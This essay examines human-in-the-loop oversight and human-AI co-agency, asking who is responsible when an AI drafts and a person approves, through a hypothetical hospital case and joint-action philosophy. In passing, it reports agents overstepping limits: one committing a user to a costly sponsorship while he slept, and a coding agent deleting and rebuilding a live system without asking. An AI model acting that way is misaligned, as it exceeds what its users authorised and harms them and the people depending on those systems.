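# Human-in-the-loop oversight and human-AI co-agency: who is responsible when an AI proposes and a human approves

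## What do "human in the loop" and "co-agency" mean?

In human-in-the-loop oversight, an AI system prepares a decision or action, and a person has to act on it, usually by approving it, before it takes effect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe it as a common recommendation in fields from healthcare to business. Developers now build AI agents (systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own) to ask their users for permission along the way. Human-AI co-agency is a newer description of much the same arrangement. In this description, the person and the system act together and each contributes to the result, rather than the person checking the system from outside. The choice of term matters mostly because people draw conclusions from it about who is responsible when something goes wrong.

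A hypothetical case helps to keep the terms apart. A hospital uses an AI system built by a company to draft replies to the messages patients send their doctors. A doctor looks at each draft and approves it before it is sent, and the hospital sets the pace of this work. One patient writes about a symptom that needs urgent care. The draft is courteous and what it says is accurate, but it doesn't tell the patient to seek care at once. The doctor sends it, and the patient waits and comes to harm.

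In this case the AI is the proposer and the doctor is the approver. The company is the provider because it develops the system, and the hospital is the deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) takes the terms "provider" and "deployer" from the EU's AI Act.

### Where the loop comes from

In engineering, a loop is a circuit in which a sensor measures the state of a process, a controller works out a correction, an actuator changes the process, and the sensor measures again. A thermostat controls a boiler this way. People became part of the loop where engineers automated machines that still needed an operator. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), for example, reviewed how a person's control of a remote underwater vehicle depends on the degree of automation. In Sheridan's definition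 of "human supervisory control", which *Society-in-the-Loop* (2017) quotes, the computer closes the loop by itself while operators program it now and then and continually receive information from it. The operators adjust the machine as it runs but don't approve its actions.

Aviation produced something closer to approval. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, cite a 1991 text by Billings that describes "management by consent" in the cockpit, which requires the pilot's involvement. They also think the loop has become a bad metaphor. In Sheridan's circuit, information flows in from the sensors and instructions flow back to the actuators. When a doctor approves a reply, it goes to the patient and nothing comes back. Everyday speech adds to the confusion, because keeping a colleague "in the loop" means keeping them informed without expecting them to do anything. A doctor who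 merely receives copies of the AI's replies is in the loop in this second sense. Wilson and colleagues worry that companies and commentators profit from this confusion, a practice they call "humanwashing", after greenwashing.

The second source is the debate over autonomous weapons, which gave the terms sharper definitions. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by the human's role. A weapon with a human in the loop can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without human input. Human Rights Watch (2013) later matched these labels to a 2012 US Defense Department directive, in which the on-the-loop weapon is a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

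Even these definitions can be hard to apply. *Losing Humanity* reports two accounts of the C-RAM, a US Army gun that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds. According to an Army publication, a human operator certifies the target, which seems to put a human in the loop. According to the military writer Peter W. Singer, the operator has only a veto and about half a second to use it, which would barely put the operator on the loop. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous when human supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of the loop.

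Responsibility was part of this debate from early on. Human Rights Watch argued that if a fully autonomous weapon committed an unlawful act, it would be difficult and arguably unfair to hold the commander, programmer or manufacturer liable, and nobody could punish the robot. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where it seems that someone should be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

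Machine learning is the third source and the oddest fit. There the human in the loop is often an annotator, who labels the examples that the system selects because it is least certain about them. The system then improves by learning from those labels. Wilson and colleagues grant that this is a real loop, because the person's answers change the system. But its designers built it to teach the system, and supplying labels does not in itself protect anyone from a bad decision.

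Mitchell and colleagues hold that the user of an AI agent now combines the human roles from all three lineages. The user is expected to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and to authorise consequential actions, as in weapons, and the user's responses may become training data, as in machine learning. The doctor's click could serve all three purposes, because it releases the reply, is the last chance to catch a dangerous one, and may shape the next version of the system if the company collects the doctor's corrections.

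### In, on and over the loop

Baum and Laux propose defining the terms by what happens when the person does nothing, rather than by where the person stands relative to the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces outputs by default but the person can prevent, change or override them.

If the hospital's doctor is in the loop, the drafts pile up while the doctor is at lunch, and no patient gets a reply. If the hospital instead sends every reply after ten minutes unless a doctor stops it, the doctor is on the loop, and all the replies go out unread during lunch. An older and influential scale of automation, by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, treats these two arrangements as levels 5 and 6 of a gradual increase in machine authority. Baum and Laux object that the scale obscures a change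 of kind between the two levels. The hospital example suggests that they are right, because the doctor's absence has opposite effects in the two arrangements.

People on the loop also differ in when they can intervene. A doctor who has ten minutes to veto a reply can still stop it, but one who reads last week's replies on a Monday can only get the system changed for future patients. Baum and Laux call the first kind of involvement synchronous and the second asynchronous. The difference is whether the person can step in before the particular output takes effect, however long that takes.

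"Over the loop" is a looser term. Its nearest equivalent in their scheme is "anticipatory involvement", in which a person sets limits before the system runs and revises them based on how it behaves. The hospital might allow the system to answer questions about appointments but forbid it to answer any about chest pain. The person over the loop decides which kinds of reply are allowed but never sees the individual replies.

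One person can hold several of these positions. In Baum and Laux's example, a driver confirms each lane change (in the loop) and can override the car's choice of route (on the loop). The driver may also adjust in advance how readily the emergency brake responds, but cannot intervene once it activates.

"Human oversight" means something different from each of these terms. Mitchell and colleagues use it broadly, for the mechanisms by which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override what an automated system does. Baum and Laux define an overseer more strictly, as someone systematically prepared and well placed to monitor a system and intervene to substantially reduce its risks. Under the strict definition, having to click "approve" on every draft makes the doctor a necessary part of the process but does not, by itself, make the doctor an overseer of it. The doctor could be both, but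 would then have to run the process and keep a critical distance from it at the same time.

Nearly all practitioners in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a move to humans on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. One exception to this expected move was a defence-surveillance project, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions whatever the technology can do.

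### Co-agency

The word "co-agency" came into discussions of AI agents from research on education. Poudyal (2026), in *Reclaiming Epistemic Agency*, uses it for a redistribution of agency from people to generative AI in the classroom, citing Godwin-Jones (2024) for the term. On this view, a system that writes, gives feedback and assesses does some of what students and teachers used to do, so learning now comes out of the relation between people and the system. A student planning an essay might let the AI suggest goals and find sources but keep the final say over the goals. Poudyal insists that distributed agency does not mean equal agency, and that people remain accountable for what they claim to know.

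By 2026 authors were applying the word "co-agency" to AI agents at work. *From Assistants to Agents*, an article in the journal *AI and Ethics*, sets out a four-dimensional framework for human-AI co-agency. Its author explains in *Behind the Paper* that the starting point was action "distributed across humans, artificial systems, and governance structures". On this account, the AI's apparent initiative depends on human decisions, institutional goals and technical design. In *Human–AI Co‑Agency in Clinical Decision-Making*, Bankuoru Egala, Afful-Dadzie and Boateng (2026) apply the word to medicine, proposing case studies of how people in Ghanaian healthcare institutions delegate, share, override and reclaim the authority to decide. The paper is a research plan and has no findings yet.

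These authors mostly use "co-agency" in a weak sense, meaning that the human and the AI both causally contribute to what happens. Research on creative work with AI comes closer to a strong sense, in which both act with a shared aim. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025) review 134 papers in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation* and describe co-creation as often a partnership in which humans and AI contribute their strengths "towards shared creative goals". But the review ascribes intentional agency to humans and only "apparent agency" to machines, meaning that people perceive machines as able to think and act. *Acting with AI* (2026) goes further and uses a philosophical theory of joint action to argue that current systems don't share a plan with their users at all.

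The two senses are easy to confuse. The doctor and the AI are co-agents in the weak sense, since the harmful reply needed both a draft and a click. But it also needed the hospital's schedule and a working mail server, and nobody blames the server. The strong sense would carry more moral weight, and whether it applies is disputed. Showing that the AI is a co-agent in the weak sense doesn't by itself show that it shares responsibility in any richer way than the server does.

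### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "co-agency". Five of its meanings matter when an AI proposes and a person approves, and everyday examples show that someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another.

| Kind | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Causal responsibility | Being part of why something happened | A storm is responsible for a broken roof. |
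| Role responsibility | Having duties that come with a position | A lifeguard is responsible for the swimmers, even on a day when nobody gets into trouble. |
| Answerability | Being the one from whom others may demand an account | A minister has to explain a department's mistake to parliament, though a clerk made it. |
| Blameworthiness | Deserving blame for an act or omission | A driver reads a text message and hits a cyclist. |
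| Liability | A legal duty to compensate or be penalised | A firm pays for damage that its delivery driver caused, though the firm itself did nothing wrong. |

The doctor clearly has the first two, because the reply would not have gone out without the approval, and looking after patients is a doctor's job. The causal part depends on the arrangement. Under a ten-minute veto, a doctor who saw the same reply and did not stop it would, on Baum and Laux's account, have made no causal difference to it. (Many philosophers count omissions as causes and would disagree.) That doctor could still deserve blame, because letting something happen can be a failure of duty.

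*Society-in-the-Loop* says that one reason to want a human in the loop is to reassure the public that somebody would bear the consequences of a mistake and therefore has an incentive to make fewer of them. This supports making the person answerable, or perhaps liable, but it does not show that the person would deserve the blame. The incentive is also useless if the person has no real means of preventing the mistake.

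Whether someone deserves blame usually depends on two conditions, control and knowledge. Aristotle treated acts done under force or through ignorance as involuntary. The control condition requires that the person could have acted otherwise in a way that mattered to the outcome. The knowledge condition requires that the person knew, or should have known, what they were doing and what might come of it. Because the condition includes what a person should have known, a doctor who never reads the drafts cannot plead ignorance of what was in them.

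Engineers have their own version of the control condition. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (air traffic management), Dekker recalls Charlie Billings, by then retired from NASA, arguing that you cannot hold people responsible for something over which they lack full authority. Taken literally, this is too strong, because people often share control and still deserve some of the blame. Billings seems to have meant that designers should leave the human controller in charge, since everyone will hold the controller responsible in the end.

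A failure of the knowledge condition can be harder to notice. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) described operators in automated plants whose remaining task was to monitor the machinery and take over in an emergency. Operators who ran a plant by hand came in a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly from an automatic system has no such preparation. She called the monitoring job "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or maintain the abilities that the responsibility requires. In the table's terms, the operator has a role responsibility without the means to fulfil it. A doctor who opens a draft about a patient they have never met is in a milder version of this position. The mistake in the draft is an omission, so there may be no wrong sentence for the doctor to notice.

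The hospital case as described so far doesn't show whether either condition is met, but four details would help to settle this. The first is how long the doctor has for each draft, which could be ten seconds or ten minutes. The second is whether the doctor can edit the draft, since a doctor who can add a line about urgent care has more control than one who can only accept or reject the whole text. The third is whether the screen shows the patient's message and medical record next to the draft, or the draft alone. The fourth is how many drafts the doctor has to review, since the fatal omission could be in the fifth reply of the morning or the two-hundredth.

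## Can a person and an AI act together?

Two strangers may walk down the same street at the same pace, well aware of each other, without going for a walk together. Philosophers of action have tried to say what the strangers lack, and Michael Bratman and Margaret Gilbert have given two of the most influential answers. Such answers can be used to test for co-agency in the strong sense. If the doctor and the drafting system also lack what the strangers lack, they act together only in the weak sense that each causally contributes to the reply.

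### Shared plans and joint commitment

Bratman set out his account in a 1992 paper, *Shared Cooperative Activity*. It starts from three features, which Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists as mutual responsiveness, commitment to the joint activity and commitment to mutual support. Bratman then looks for intentions that would produce these features. For two neighbours who paint a house together, his conditions come to roughly this:

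1. Each neighbour intends that the two of them paint the house, and not merely to paint a part of it.
2. Each intends that they do so by way of both neighbours' intentions and of subplans that mesh. A subplan is a person's more detailed plan for getting the job done. The subplans clash if one neighbour plans to paint the whole house red and the other plans to paint it all blue.
3. Neither forces the other to take part. A gangster who locks a rival in the boot of his car and drives to New York may intend that they go there "together", but the two aren't cooperating.
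4. Each would help the other in at least some circumstances. Two people who sing a duet, but would each let the other founder over a forgotten line, fail this condition.
5. All of this is common knowledge between them. Each knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

The neighbours must also respond to each other as they paint. Bratman revised the account in a 2014 book, and *Shared Agency in Modest Sociality* explains that the demand for meshing subplans now follows from a broader demand that each person intend the activity to go ahead through this mutual responsiveness. The neighbours' movements must therefore fit together because of intentions that each of them has about both of them.

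Gilbert (1990) argues in *Walking Together* that matching goals are not enough for two people to act together, even when both know about them. She imagines Sue and Jack walking next to each other, each wanting to continue and knowing that the other does too. Then Jack draws ahead. If they are out for a walk together, Sue is entitled to rebuke him mildly, and Jack has an obligation to wait or slow down. If they merely have matching goals, Sue may wish that Jack would slow down, but she has no standing to complain. Gilbert thinks this standing comes from an exchange in which each expresses willingness to join the other in accepting the goal. For example, Jack asks whether he may join Sue, and she says that she would like some company. This commits both of them at once, and neither can cancel the commitment alone.

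Gilbert (2022), in *A Simple Theory of Acting Together*, calls this bond a joint commitment. If Marta and José are walking together, Marta has the standing to demand that José keep going and to rebuke him if he stops. Gilbert treats both kinds of standing as equivalent to José having an obligation to Marta. The obligation need not be moral, since people with no concept of moral duty could presumably still go for a walk together. Bratman agrees that people who act together usually owe each other something, but he traces this to ordinary moral reasons, such as the duty not to let down someone you have encouraged to rely on you.

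### The doctor and the drafting system

The simplest version of the hospital's system only writes a draft and displays it. It easily meets Bratman's condition about force, because it can't compel the doctor to do anything. The hospital can, but it isn't the proposed partner. Bratman's other conditions are harder for the system to meet.

The first requires both the person and the AI to have an intention, and philosophers disagree about whether current AI systems have any. Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a May 2026 symposium held by the Canadian research consortium IVADO. Anandi Hattiangadi argued there that large language models, the text-generating systems behind most AI agents, have no beliefs, desires or intentions and only reproduce patterns in language. Jeff Sebo instead distinguished levels of agency. The lowest requires only goal-directed behaviour,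 interaction with an environment and some adaptive autonomy, and the next also requires beliefs, desires and intentions.

Even if the drafting system has something like the goal of producing a suitable reply, Bratman requires more. The system would have to intend that it and the doctor answer the patient, partly through the doctor's own intention, and writing a draft does not require that intention. The doctor may not have it either. A doctor who wants to clear the inbox before lunch intends to use the system as one would use a template.

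The two subplans usually fit together, since the system writes and the doctor checks. But they fit because the hospital bought the system and arranged the work around it. In the case of the urgent symptom they did not fit, and neither the doctor nor the system was trying to make them fit. The doctor may have been relying on the system to raise anything urgent, while the company designed the system assuming that a doctor would add such advice. Two people who intended their subplans to fit together would have had a reason to discover the mismatch.

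Responsiveness goes only one way, because the doctor reacts to the draft but the system doesn't react to the doctor. A junior doctor who saw that her senior was exhausted might support him by putting the worrying message at the top of the pile or telephoning him about it. The drafting system would do this only if someone had built an alert for it. Such an alert would help, but it wouldn't meet the condition of mutual support, because the willingness to help belongs to the people who built it. Common knowledge is also missing, because the doctor doesn't know what information the system used, and this simple system keeps no record of what the doctor knows or has noticed.

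*Acting with AI* also lists five conditions for shared activity, but it replaces the commitment to mutual support in Bratman's 1992 paper with a commitment to persist. This change makes machines look closer to meeting the conditions than they should. A system appears persistent if it keeps track of a long conversation, but helping a partner in difficulty requires some sign that it has noticed the difficulty.

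Gilbert's test gives a clearer result. If a junior doctor had written the harmful draft, the senior doctor could say, "You should have told her to come in," and the junior could answer, "You should have read it before you sent it." Each would have the standing to complain. A doctor may well swear at the drafting system, but any serious complaint goes to the hospital or the company. If the system displays a warning that the doctor is approving drafts too quickly, the hospital is still the one with the standing to criticise. The doctor also doesn't need the program's agreement to close it, but may need the hospital's.

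Gilbert's account offers a promising argument that a chatbot can act together with a person, but on that account the chatbot still lacks the capacity to be under an obligation. Gilbert holds that commitment arises from what people express, and she allows that two people who agree to walk to the bank have a collective goal even if both are secretly insincere. A chatbot that prints "Happy to help" has perhaps expressed as much willingness as an insincere person does. But an insincere person can still owe something and be at fault for not doing it. Nobody has shown this of a chatbot, and expressing willingness more convincingly wouldn't give it that capacity.

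### Nyholm's supervised agents

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, is more favourable to the idea that a person and an AI can act together, because he sets less demanding conditions for it. He argues against Robert Sparrow and others who think autonomous machines create a responsibility gap. Sparrow's argument, like Human Rights Watch's, concerns weapons that programmers and commanders can't fully control.

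Nyholm replies that a lack of control isn't enough to create a responsibility gap. Someone who knowingly uses a dangerous device that runs on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the harm it does, even though nobody could predict that harm. A gap would arise only if the machine acted independently in some serious sense. He therefore asks what sort of agency machines have, and distinguishes four kinds by what an agent can do within a limited domain.

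| Kind of agency | What the agent can do | Who has it, according to Nyholm |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Pursue a goal in a way that responds to its surroundings | A robot that looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket |
| Principled | Pursue a goal while keeping to rules | An automated car that obeys traffic law |
| Supervised and deferential | Do this under an authority who can stop it or take over | The same car, under its driver or its engineers; a small child |
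| Responsible | Understand criticism, and defend or change its conduct in response | Adults, but neither the car nor the small child |

According to Nyholm, whether a supervised agent is acting individually or collaborating depends on who started the activity. A child who plays with toys while a parent watches is acting individually. If the parent tells the child to rake the leaves and watches to make sure it goes well, the two are collaborating, even though the child does most of the work. An automated car is like the child raking leaves. The passenger chooses the destination, designers and lawmakers choose the rules, and somebody can always step in. Nyholm concludes that the car collaborates with humans and that the humans lead.

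Collaboration in this sense doesn't make the machine responsible. Nyholm imagines an adult and a child who rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child holds the gun, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. People would hold the adult responsible, because the adult initiated and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent of the two. Nyholm applies the same reasoning to a commander who sets a military robot's goals.

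That leaves the matter of which human is responsible, and Nyholm illustrates it with two crashes from 2016. When one of Google's self-driving test cars hit a bus, Google accepted some of the responsibility. When a man died in a Tesla on autopilot, Tesla maintained that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm can make sense of both positions, because a Tesla driver has the job of supervising the car, whereas Google's engineers monitored and updated theirs. He offers a set of questions in place of a formula:

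- Under whose supervision and control is the machine operating?
- Who can start it, take over from it or at least stop it?
- Whose preferences does it follow?
- Who is better placed to observe what it actually does?
- Who understands, at least broadly, how it works?

He adds that ownership and roles can make people responsible for things they don't directly control.

In the hospital, these questions have different answers. The doctor can stop a single reply, but only the hospital can switch the system off. The drafts follow preferences about tone and length that the hospital and the company chose. A doctor who sees drafts one at a time is badly placed to notice that the system regularly leaves out urgent advice. The hospital or the company could find this by checking many drafts. Nyholm describes, but doesn't try to settle, a similar difficulty for a private car owner, who sets the destination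 while the manufacturer determines how the car gets there.

### Collaborators or instruments?

Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, grants that current AI has supervised agency but denies that people collaborate with it. On his view, people are responsible because they use certain sorts of agents as instruments, and AI is in principle no different in this respect from the animals people use. A sheepdog, for example, pursues a goal, keeps to the rules of its training and stops when the shepherd whistles. If it drives the flock onto a road, people will hold the shepherd responsible without needing a theory of joint action.

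The sheepdog example also shows how little Nyholm's "collaboration" requires. Someone else sets the dog's goal and supervises its work, so the dog collaborates by Nyholm's criterion. He cites Gilbert for the idea of doing things together, but his criterion requires neither her joint commitment nor Bratman's interlocking intentions. The bank robbery example also gives his view little support. An adult who gets a small child to hold up a bank has used the child, and criminal law treats the child as an "innocent agent" through whom the adult commits the crime. The adult would be just as guilty if the two had not acted together in any interesting sense. Köhler's argument about whether "collaboration" is the right word seems stronger than Nyholm's.

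The choice of word matters less for responsibility than one might expect. Both philosophers hold humans responsible, and both then need to know which humans. Köhler has to ask who uses the instrument, and Nyholm has to ask who leads the collaboration. A shepherd chooses the goal, watches the dog and benefits from its work, so both questions have the same answer. In the hospital, these roles are split. The doctor uses the system to answer one patient, while the hospital uses the system, and arguably the doctor too, to get through thousands of messages.

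Joint action in Gilbert's full sense wouldn't settle who is responsible either. The obligations she describes hold between the partners, and the patient isn't one of them. Two surgeons who operate together owe each other attention and help as partners, but their duties to the patient come from being doctors.

The choice of word might still affect how carefully the doctor reads. A doctor who thinks of the system as a colleague may be inclined to trust it. But doctors also trust instruments such as blood analysers without checking each result, which is reasonable when somebody has established how often the instrument is wrong. Calling the drafting system an instrument does not establish its error rate.

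### Lower bars for joint action

Some philosophers think that the partners in a joint action needn't meet the same conditions. Anna Strasser calls this asymmetric joint action. Small children are the usual model. A two-year-old can build a tower with a parent without any thoughts about the parent's intentions, and the parent makes up for what the child lacks. If this counts as joint action, an artificial system's lack of such thoughts isn't by itself a reason to deny that a person can act jointly with it.

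The comparison with young children helps most with intentions about intentions and with common knowledge, where Bratman's account demands sophisticated thinking. It helps less with commitment. A toddler whose parent wanders off halfway through building a tower will often protest or pull the parent back, so the child seems to care whether they carry on. The drafting system does nothing when the doctor closes the window. Nyholm similarly notes that a small child can act on its own initiative, while an automated car cannot.

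*Conceptualizing Agency*, by Zhang and Varshney, takes from the philosopher Laurence the idea that people can act together even if only some of them know the whole plan. A sailor who hauls a rope in a storm may not know why, but can refer the question to the captain. This deference keeps the sailor's work part of what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney deny that AI can take part in such an arrangement. They think it can't defer to anyone about a common purpose because it doesn't grasp one, and that people can't defer to its understanding because it has none.

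They base this on the claim that joint action requires conscious subjects who recognise each other, so even a perfect simulation would not be enough. That makes the answer depend on whether AI systems are conscious, and a critic can reject the requirement. The point about deference doesn't depend on that requirement. If someone asks why the reply didn't mention urgent care, the doctor can only say that the draft left it out. The system may generate an explanation on request, but the doctor can't easily tell whether it gives the actual cause of the omission or merely a plausible one. The captain's explanations can also be false, but the crew can hold the captain to them.

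Christian List and Philip Pettit's work on group agency suggests another possibility, that the person and the machine together form a single agent. On their functional view, a group is an agent if it has states that work as beliefs and goals do and acts on them reasonably coherently. One reason for taking such groups seriously is a puzzle called the "discursive dilemma", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* discusses alongside the question of group minds.

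Suppose the three doctors on a panel would each discharge a patient only if the fever has gone and somebody can look after the patient at home. The first doctor thinks both conditions are met. The second accepts only that the fever has gone, and the third accepts only that there is help at home. Each condition has a two-to-one majority, but two of the three doctors would keep the patient in. If the panel votes on each condition separately and follows the result, it discharges the patient even though most of its members would not. The panel's view is therefore more than a count of its members' opinions on the discharge.

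Nothing like this happens when the doctor approves a draft. The doctor's decision prevails whenever the doctor and the system disagree, so the pair has no procedure that could give it a view of its own. The hospital is a better candidate for having its own view, since it has policies, keeps records and can revise how it works. On a functional account, the drafting system could be part of how the hospital forms its judgements without being anybody's partner. This suggests that the hospital, rather than the machine, is responsible, but it leaves open how blame is divided among the parties.

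### Agents that plan with the user

The drafting system discussed so far is easy to rule out as a joint agent because it only drafts. Newer agents also plan, ask questions and revise. Chai and Railton's *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026) describes agents that form and evaluate plans and subgoals for ends that humans mostly set. Asked to buy a cinema ticket, such an agent might check the listings and reviews, consider the user's tastes and buy the ticket. Chai and Railton count joint planning among the capacities of more sophisticated agents. They also leave open that machines could model people well enough to support mutual agreements, pointing out that people also have to guess what others are thinking from limited evidence.

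*Acting with AI* argues that AI agents offer a "functional illusion" of shared activity. They adjust to feedback, break the user's goal into steps and keep track of a long exchange, which resembles meeting Bratman's conditions. But they have no intentions about what "we" will do, no normative commitments and no genuine common knowledge. The paper uses this contrast mainly to support a proposal about tort law. In one of its cases, taken from a *New York Times* report, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or some meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs. After he said that he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid almost 4,000 euros to attend. A human assistant who understood the plan would probably have woken him before agreeing.

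The resemblance to Bratman's conditions is partly deliberate. By the 1990s, computer scientists were building formal models of joint planning around his account. Hoffman, who later worked in robotics, considered responsiveness, mutual support and meshing subplans the valuable parts of Bratman's 1992 paper, but doubted that anyone can intend another person's actions.

"Illusion" is a slightly misleading word for the result, because a user can benefit from a responsive agent without believing that it shares a plan. *Acting with AI* claims that users often mistake the imitation for the real thing and supervise less, but the only work it cites for this is about automation bias and dates from 2012, long before these agents existed.

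Suppose the hospital replaces its drafting system with an agent that reads the patient's record, picks out the symptom, asks the doctor whether the patient should come in today and rewrites the draft according to the answer. The agent does better on several of Bratman's conditions that the old system failed. The doctor and the agent adjust to each other, and the agent's question reveals a conflict between their plans before it does any harm. The doctor also learns something about what the agent took into account.

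None of this refutes Köhler, who allows that an instrument can be an agent. A sheepdog, for example, is a better instrument when it responds well to the shepherd. The new agent would weaken the instrument view only if it had something that an instrument can't have.

One possible requirement for joint action is that the AI have a goal of its own. At the IVADO symposium, Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre distinguished AI agents from agents in the philosophical sense, saying that people assign AI agents their goals from outside. As a requirement for joint action, this seems too strict. A hospital assigns a junior doctor's tasks too, and the junior doctor can still act jointly with a senior one. Sebo likewise warned against applying stricter standards to AI than to humans, whose biology and upbringing shape what they want.

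The bottom row of Nyholm's table is a more serious candidate. In 2017 he could say that an automated car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions, but an agent built on a language model can at least produce such a discussion. If the doctor objects that a draft leaves out urgent advice, the agent will probably concede the point and revise the draft. Nyholm defines kinds of agency by the functions an agent can perform, so this gives some reason to doubt his claim that machines lack responsible agency. He could answer that generating an apology isn't the same as understanding a criticism, or that the agent cannot take responsibility as a person can. Both answers are plausible, but they need an account of what understanding adds to the behaviour, which his table doesn't give.

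Agents that plan may make it harder to maintain that humans lead. *Acting with AI* distinguishes two kinds of case. In the first, a person sets the aim and the agent works out the steps. In the second, the AI gives advice and a person carries it out. The hospital's new agent can switch between the two within a single message. The hospital sets the aim of answering the patient, the agent classifies the symptom as non-urgent, and the doctor presses "send". Under Nyholm's model, this still counts as a collaboration under human supervision, but that description is accurate only if the doctor has enough time and information to disagree with the agent.

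## Does calling it oversight or co-agency change who is responsible?

If the hospital calls the doctor an overseer, investigators of the harmful reply will probably first ask why the doctor missed the problem. If it calls the doctor and the system co-agents, they are more likely to first ask why the draft left out the advice. Blame usually depends on what the doctor knew or could have done, and neither name changes that. But critics have objected to both names because each makes it easier to overlook somebody.

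### The approver as the last safeguard

Advice to businesses often describes the approver as an overseer. In *The Integrator Advantage*, Koch and Wellbrock (2026) recommend that small and medium-sized companies use "prepare-and-approve" agents, which prepare an email or a booking for an employee to confirm. They want people to retain responsibility, but that could mean the employee who confirms the result or the "process owner" in their framework, who decides what the agent is for and when it must hand a case to a human. After a mistake, the employee is easier to identify because their name is on the approval.

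In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Here the person shields the technology from blame, which Elish says can happen by accident or by intention.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water, so they shut off pumps that the automatic safety system had started, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. The presidential commission wrote that, "except for human failures", the accident would have been a minor incident. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water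 level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full throughout. The plant's managers had also told workers to cut corners when testing valves, and had kept the reactor running through weeks of trouble with the pipe that started the accident.

Elish accepts that the operators made things worse, but she objects to explanations that stop with them. So the term doesn't apply to every approver who gets blamed. If the hospital's screen shows only the draft, the doctor is much like the operators, who decided badly because they had bad information. If the screen also shows the patient's message and record, and the doctor has ten minutes to review them, it's reasonable to blame the doctor for missing the symptom.

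In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) say they think required human review often protects organisations from liability, because the review step gives them a legal defence and somebody to blame. They cite an outage at Amazon's cloud business in December 2025. By their account, the coding agent Kiro was supposed to fix a defect but deleted and rebuilt the live system without asking anyone, which caused a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon called this "user error" because an engineer's permissions were too broad.

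Medsker and Virmani go too far in saying that no human could have prevented the failure. They also say the agent needed broad permissions to do the damage, so whoever had the job of setting those permissions could have prevented it. Their account, which relies on an incident database and a company blog, doesn't establish whether that job was the engineer's.

They also argue that people who correct automated systems prevent many failures that nobody hears about, and the system gets the credit for being reliable. In the hospital, every omission the doctor quietly fixes makes the drafts look safer than they are, so the hospital has less reason to give the doctor more time.

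The best defense of calling it oversight is that appointing a safeguard gives the appointer more duties. A pool owner who hires a lifeguard has to choose someone who can swim and put the chair where the lifeguard can see the water. If a child drowns where a pillar blocks the lifeguard's view, the owner can't simply blame the lifeguard. Baum and Laux's strict definition of an overseer, as someone systematically prepared and well placed to reduce a system's risks, also gives the appointer duties. If a hospital allows a doctor ten seconds per draft, the doctor isn't an overseer under that definition, even if the hospital uses the title, and the hospital is at fault.

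This reply seems right about what the word should mean, but it may not help the doctor much, because the hospital will often write the first account of what went wrong.

### What an attentive approver will accept

The oversight description also makes the approval look like the whole decision, although whoever chose the proposal has already ruled out most of the alternatives. This weakness would remain even if every approver had plenty of time.

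Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled this for local referendums on public spending. A school superintendent, for example, proposes a budget, and residents can vote yes or no but can't propose a different figure. If they vote no, spending falls back to a level fixed in advance by law. A superintendent who wants the largest possible budget will propose the most that a majority still prefers to the fallback.

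The same reasoning works with a single approver. Suppose the hospital also uses an AI system to propose courses of physiotherapy. The hospital earns money from each session and has set the system to aim for 12. The doctor thinks 5 sessions would be right for one patient but can only approve or refuse the plan, and refusal leaves the patient with 0. The doctor judges a plan by its distance from 5, so any plan of up to 10 sessions is at least as good as refusing. The system therefore proposes 10, the closest to 12 that the doctor will accept, and the doctor approves.

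In general, if refusal results in *f* and the approver's ideal is a higher value, *v*, the approver accepts anything from *f* to 2*v* − *f*. A proposer whose target is above *v* offers the target or 2*v* − *f*, whichever is lower.

The doctor in this example reads the plan carefully and makes no mistake, yet the patient gets 10 sessions when the doctor thinks 5 would be right. The doctor's attention has some effect, since someone who approved everything would have approved all 12. But careful reading can't reduce the number from 10 to 5, because the doctor was never offered a plan with 5.

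A better fallback can reduce the number of sessions the doctor will accept. If refusal left the patient with a standard course of 4 sessions, the doctor would accept at most 6. Romer and Rosenthal concluded that voters can be better off if the proposer may impose some taxes without asking them, because the proposer can then no longer threaten them with having no service. In the hospital, a system that could book 4 sessions by itself and needed approval only for more would end up at 6, while one that needed approval for every session would end up at 10. So requiring approval for more things can leave the approver with less influence over the result.

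A change in Oregon's school budget rules later provided a test of the theory. Before 1987, a school district whose voters rejected its proposal often fell back to zero or very low spending. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in nominal terms. Corcoran and the model's inventors, Romer and Rosenthal, found in *The twilight of the setter* that the safety net sharply limited districts' ability to use the fallback as a threat.

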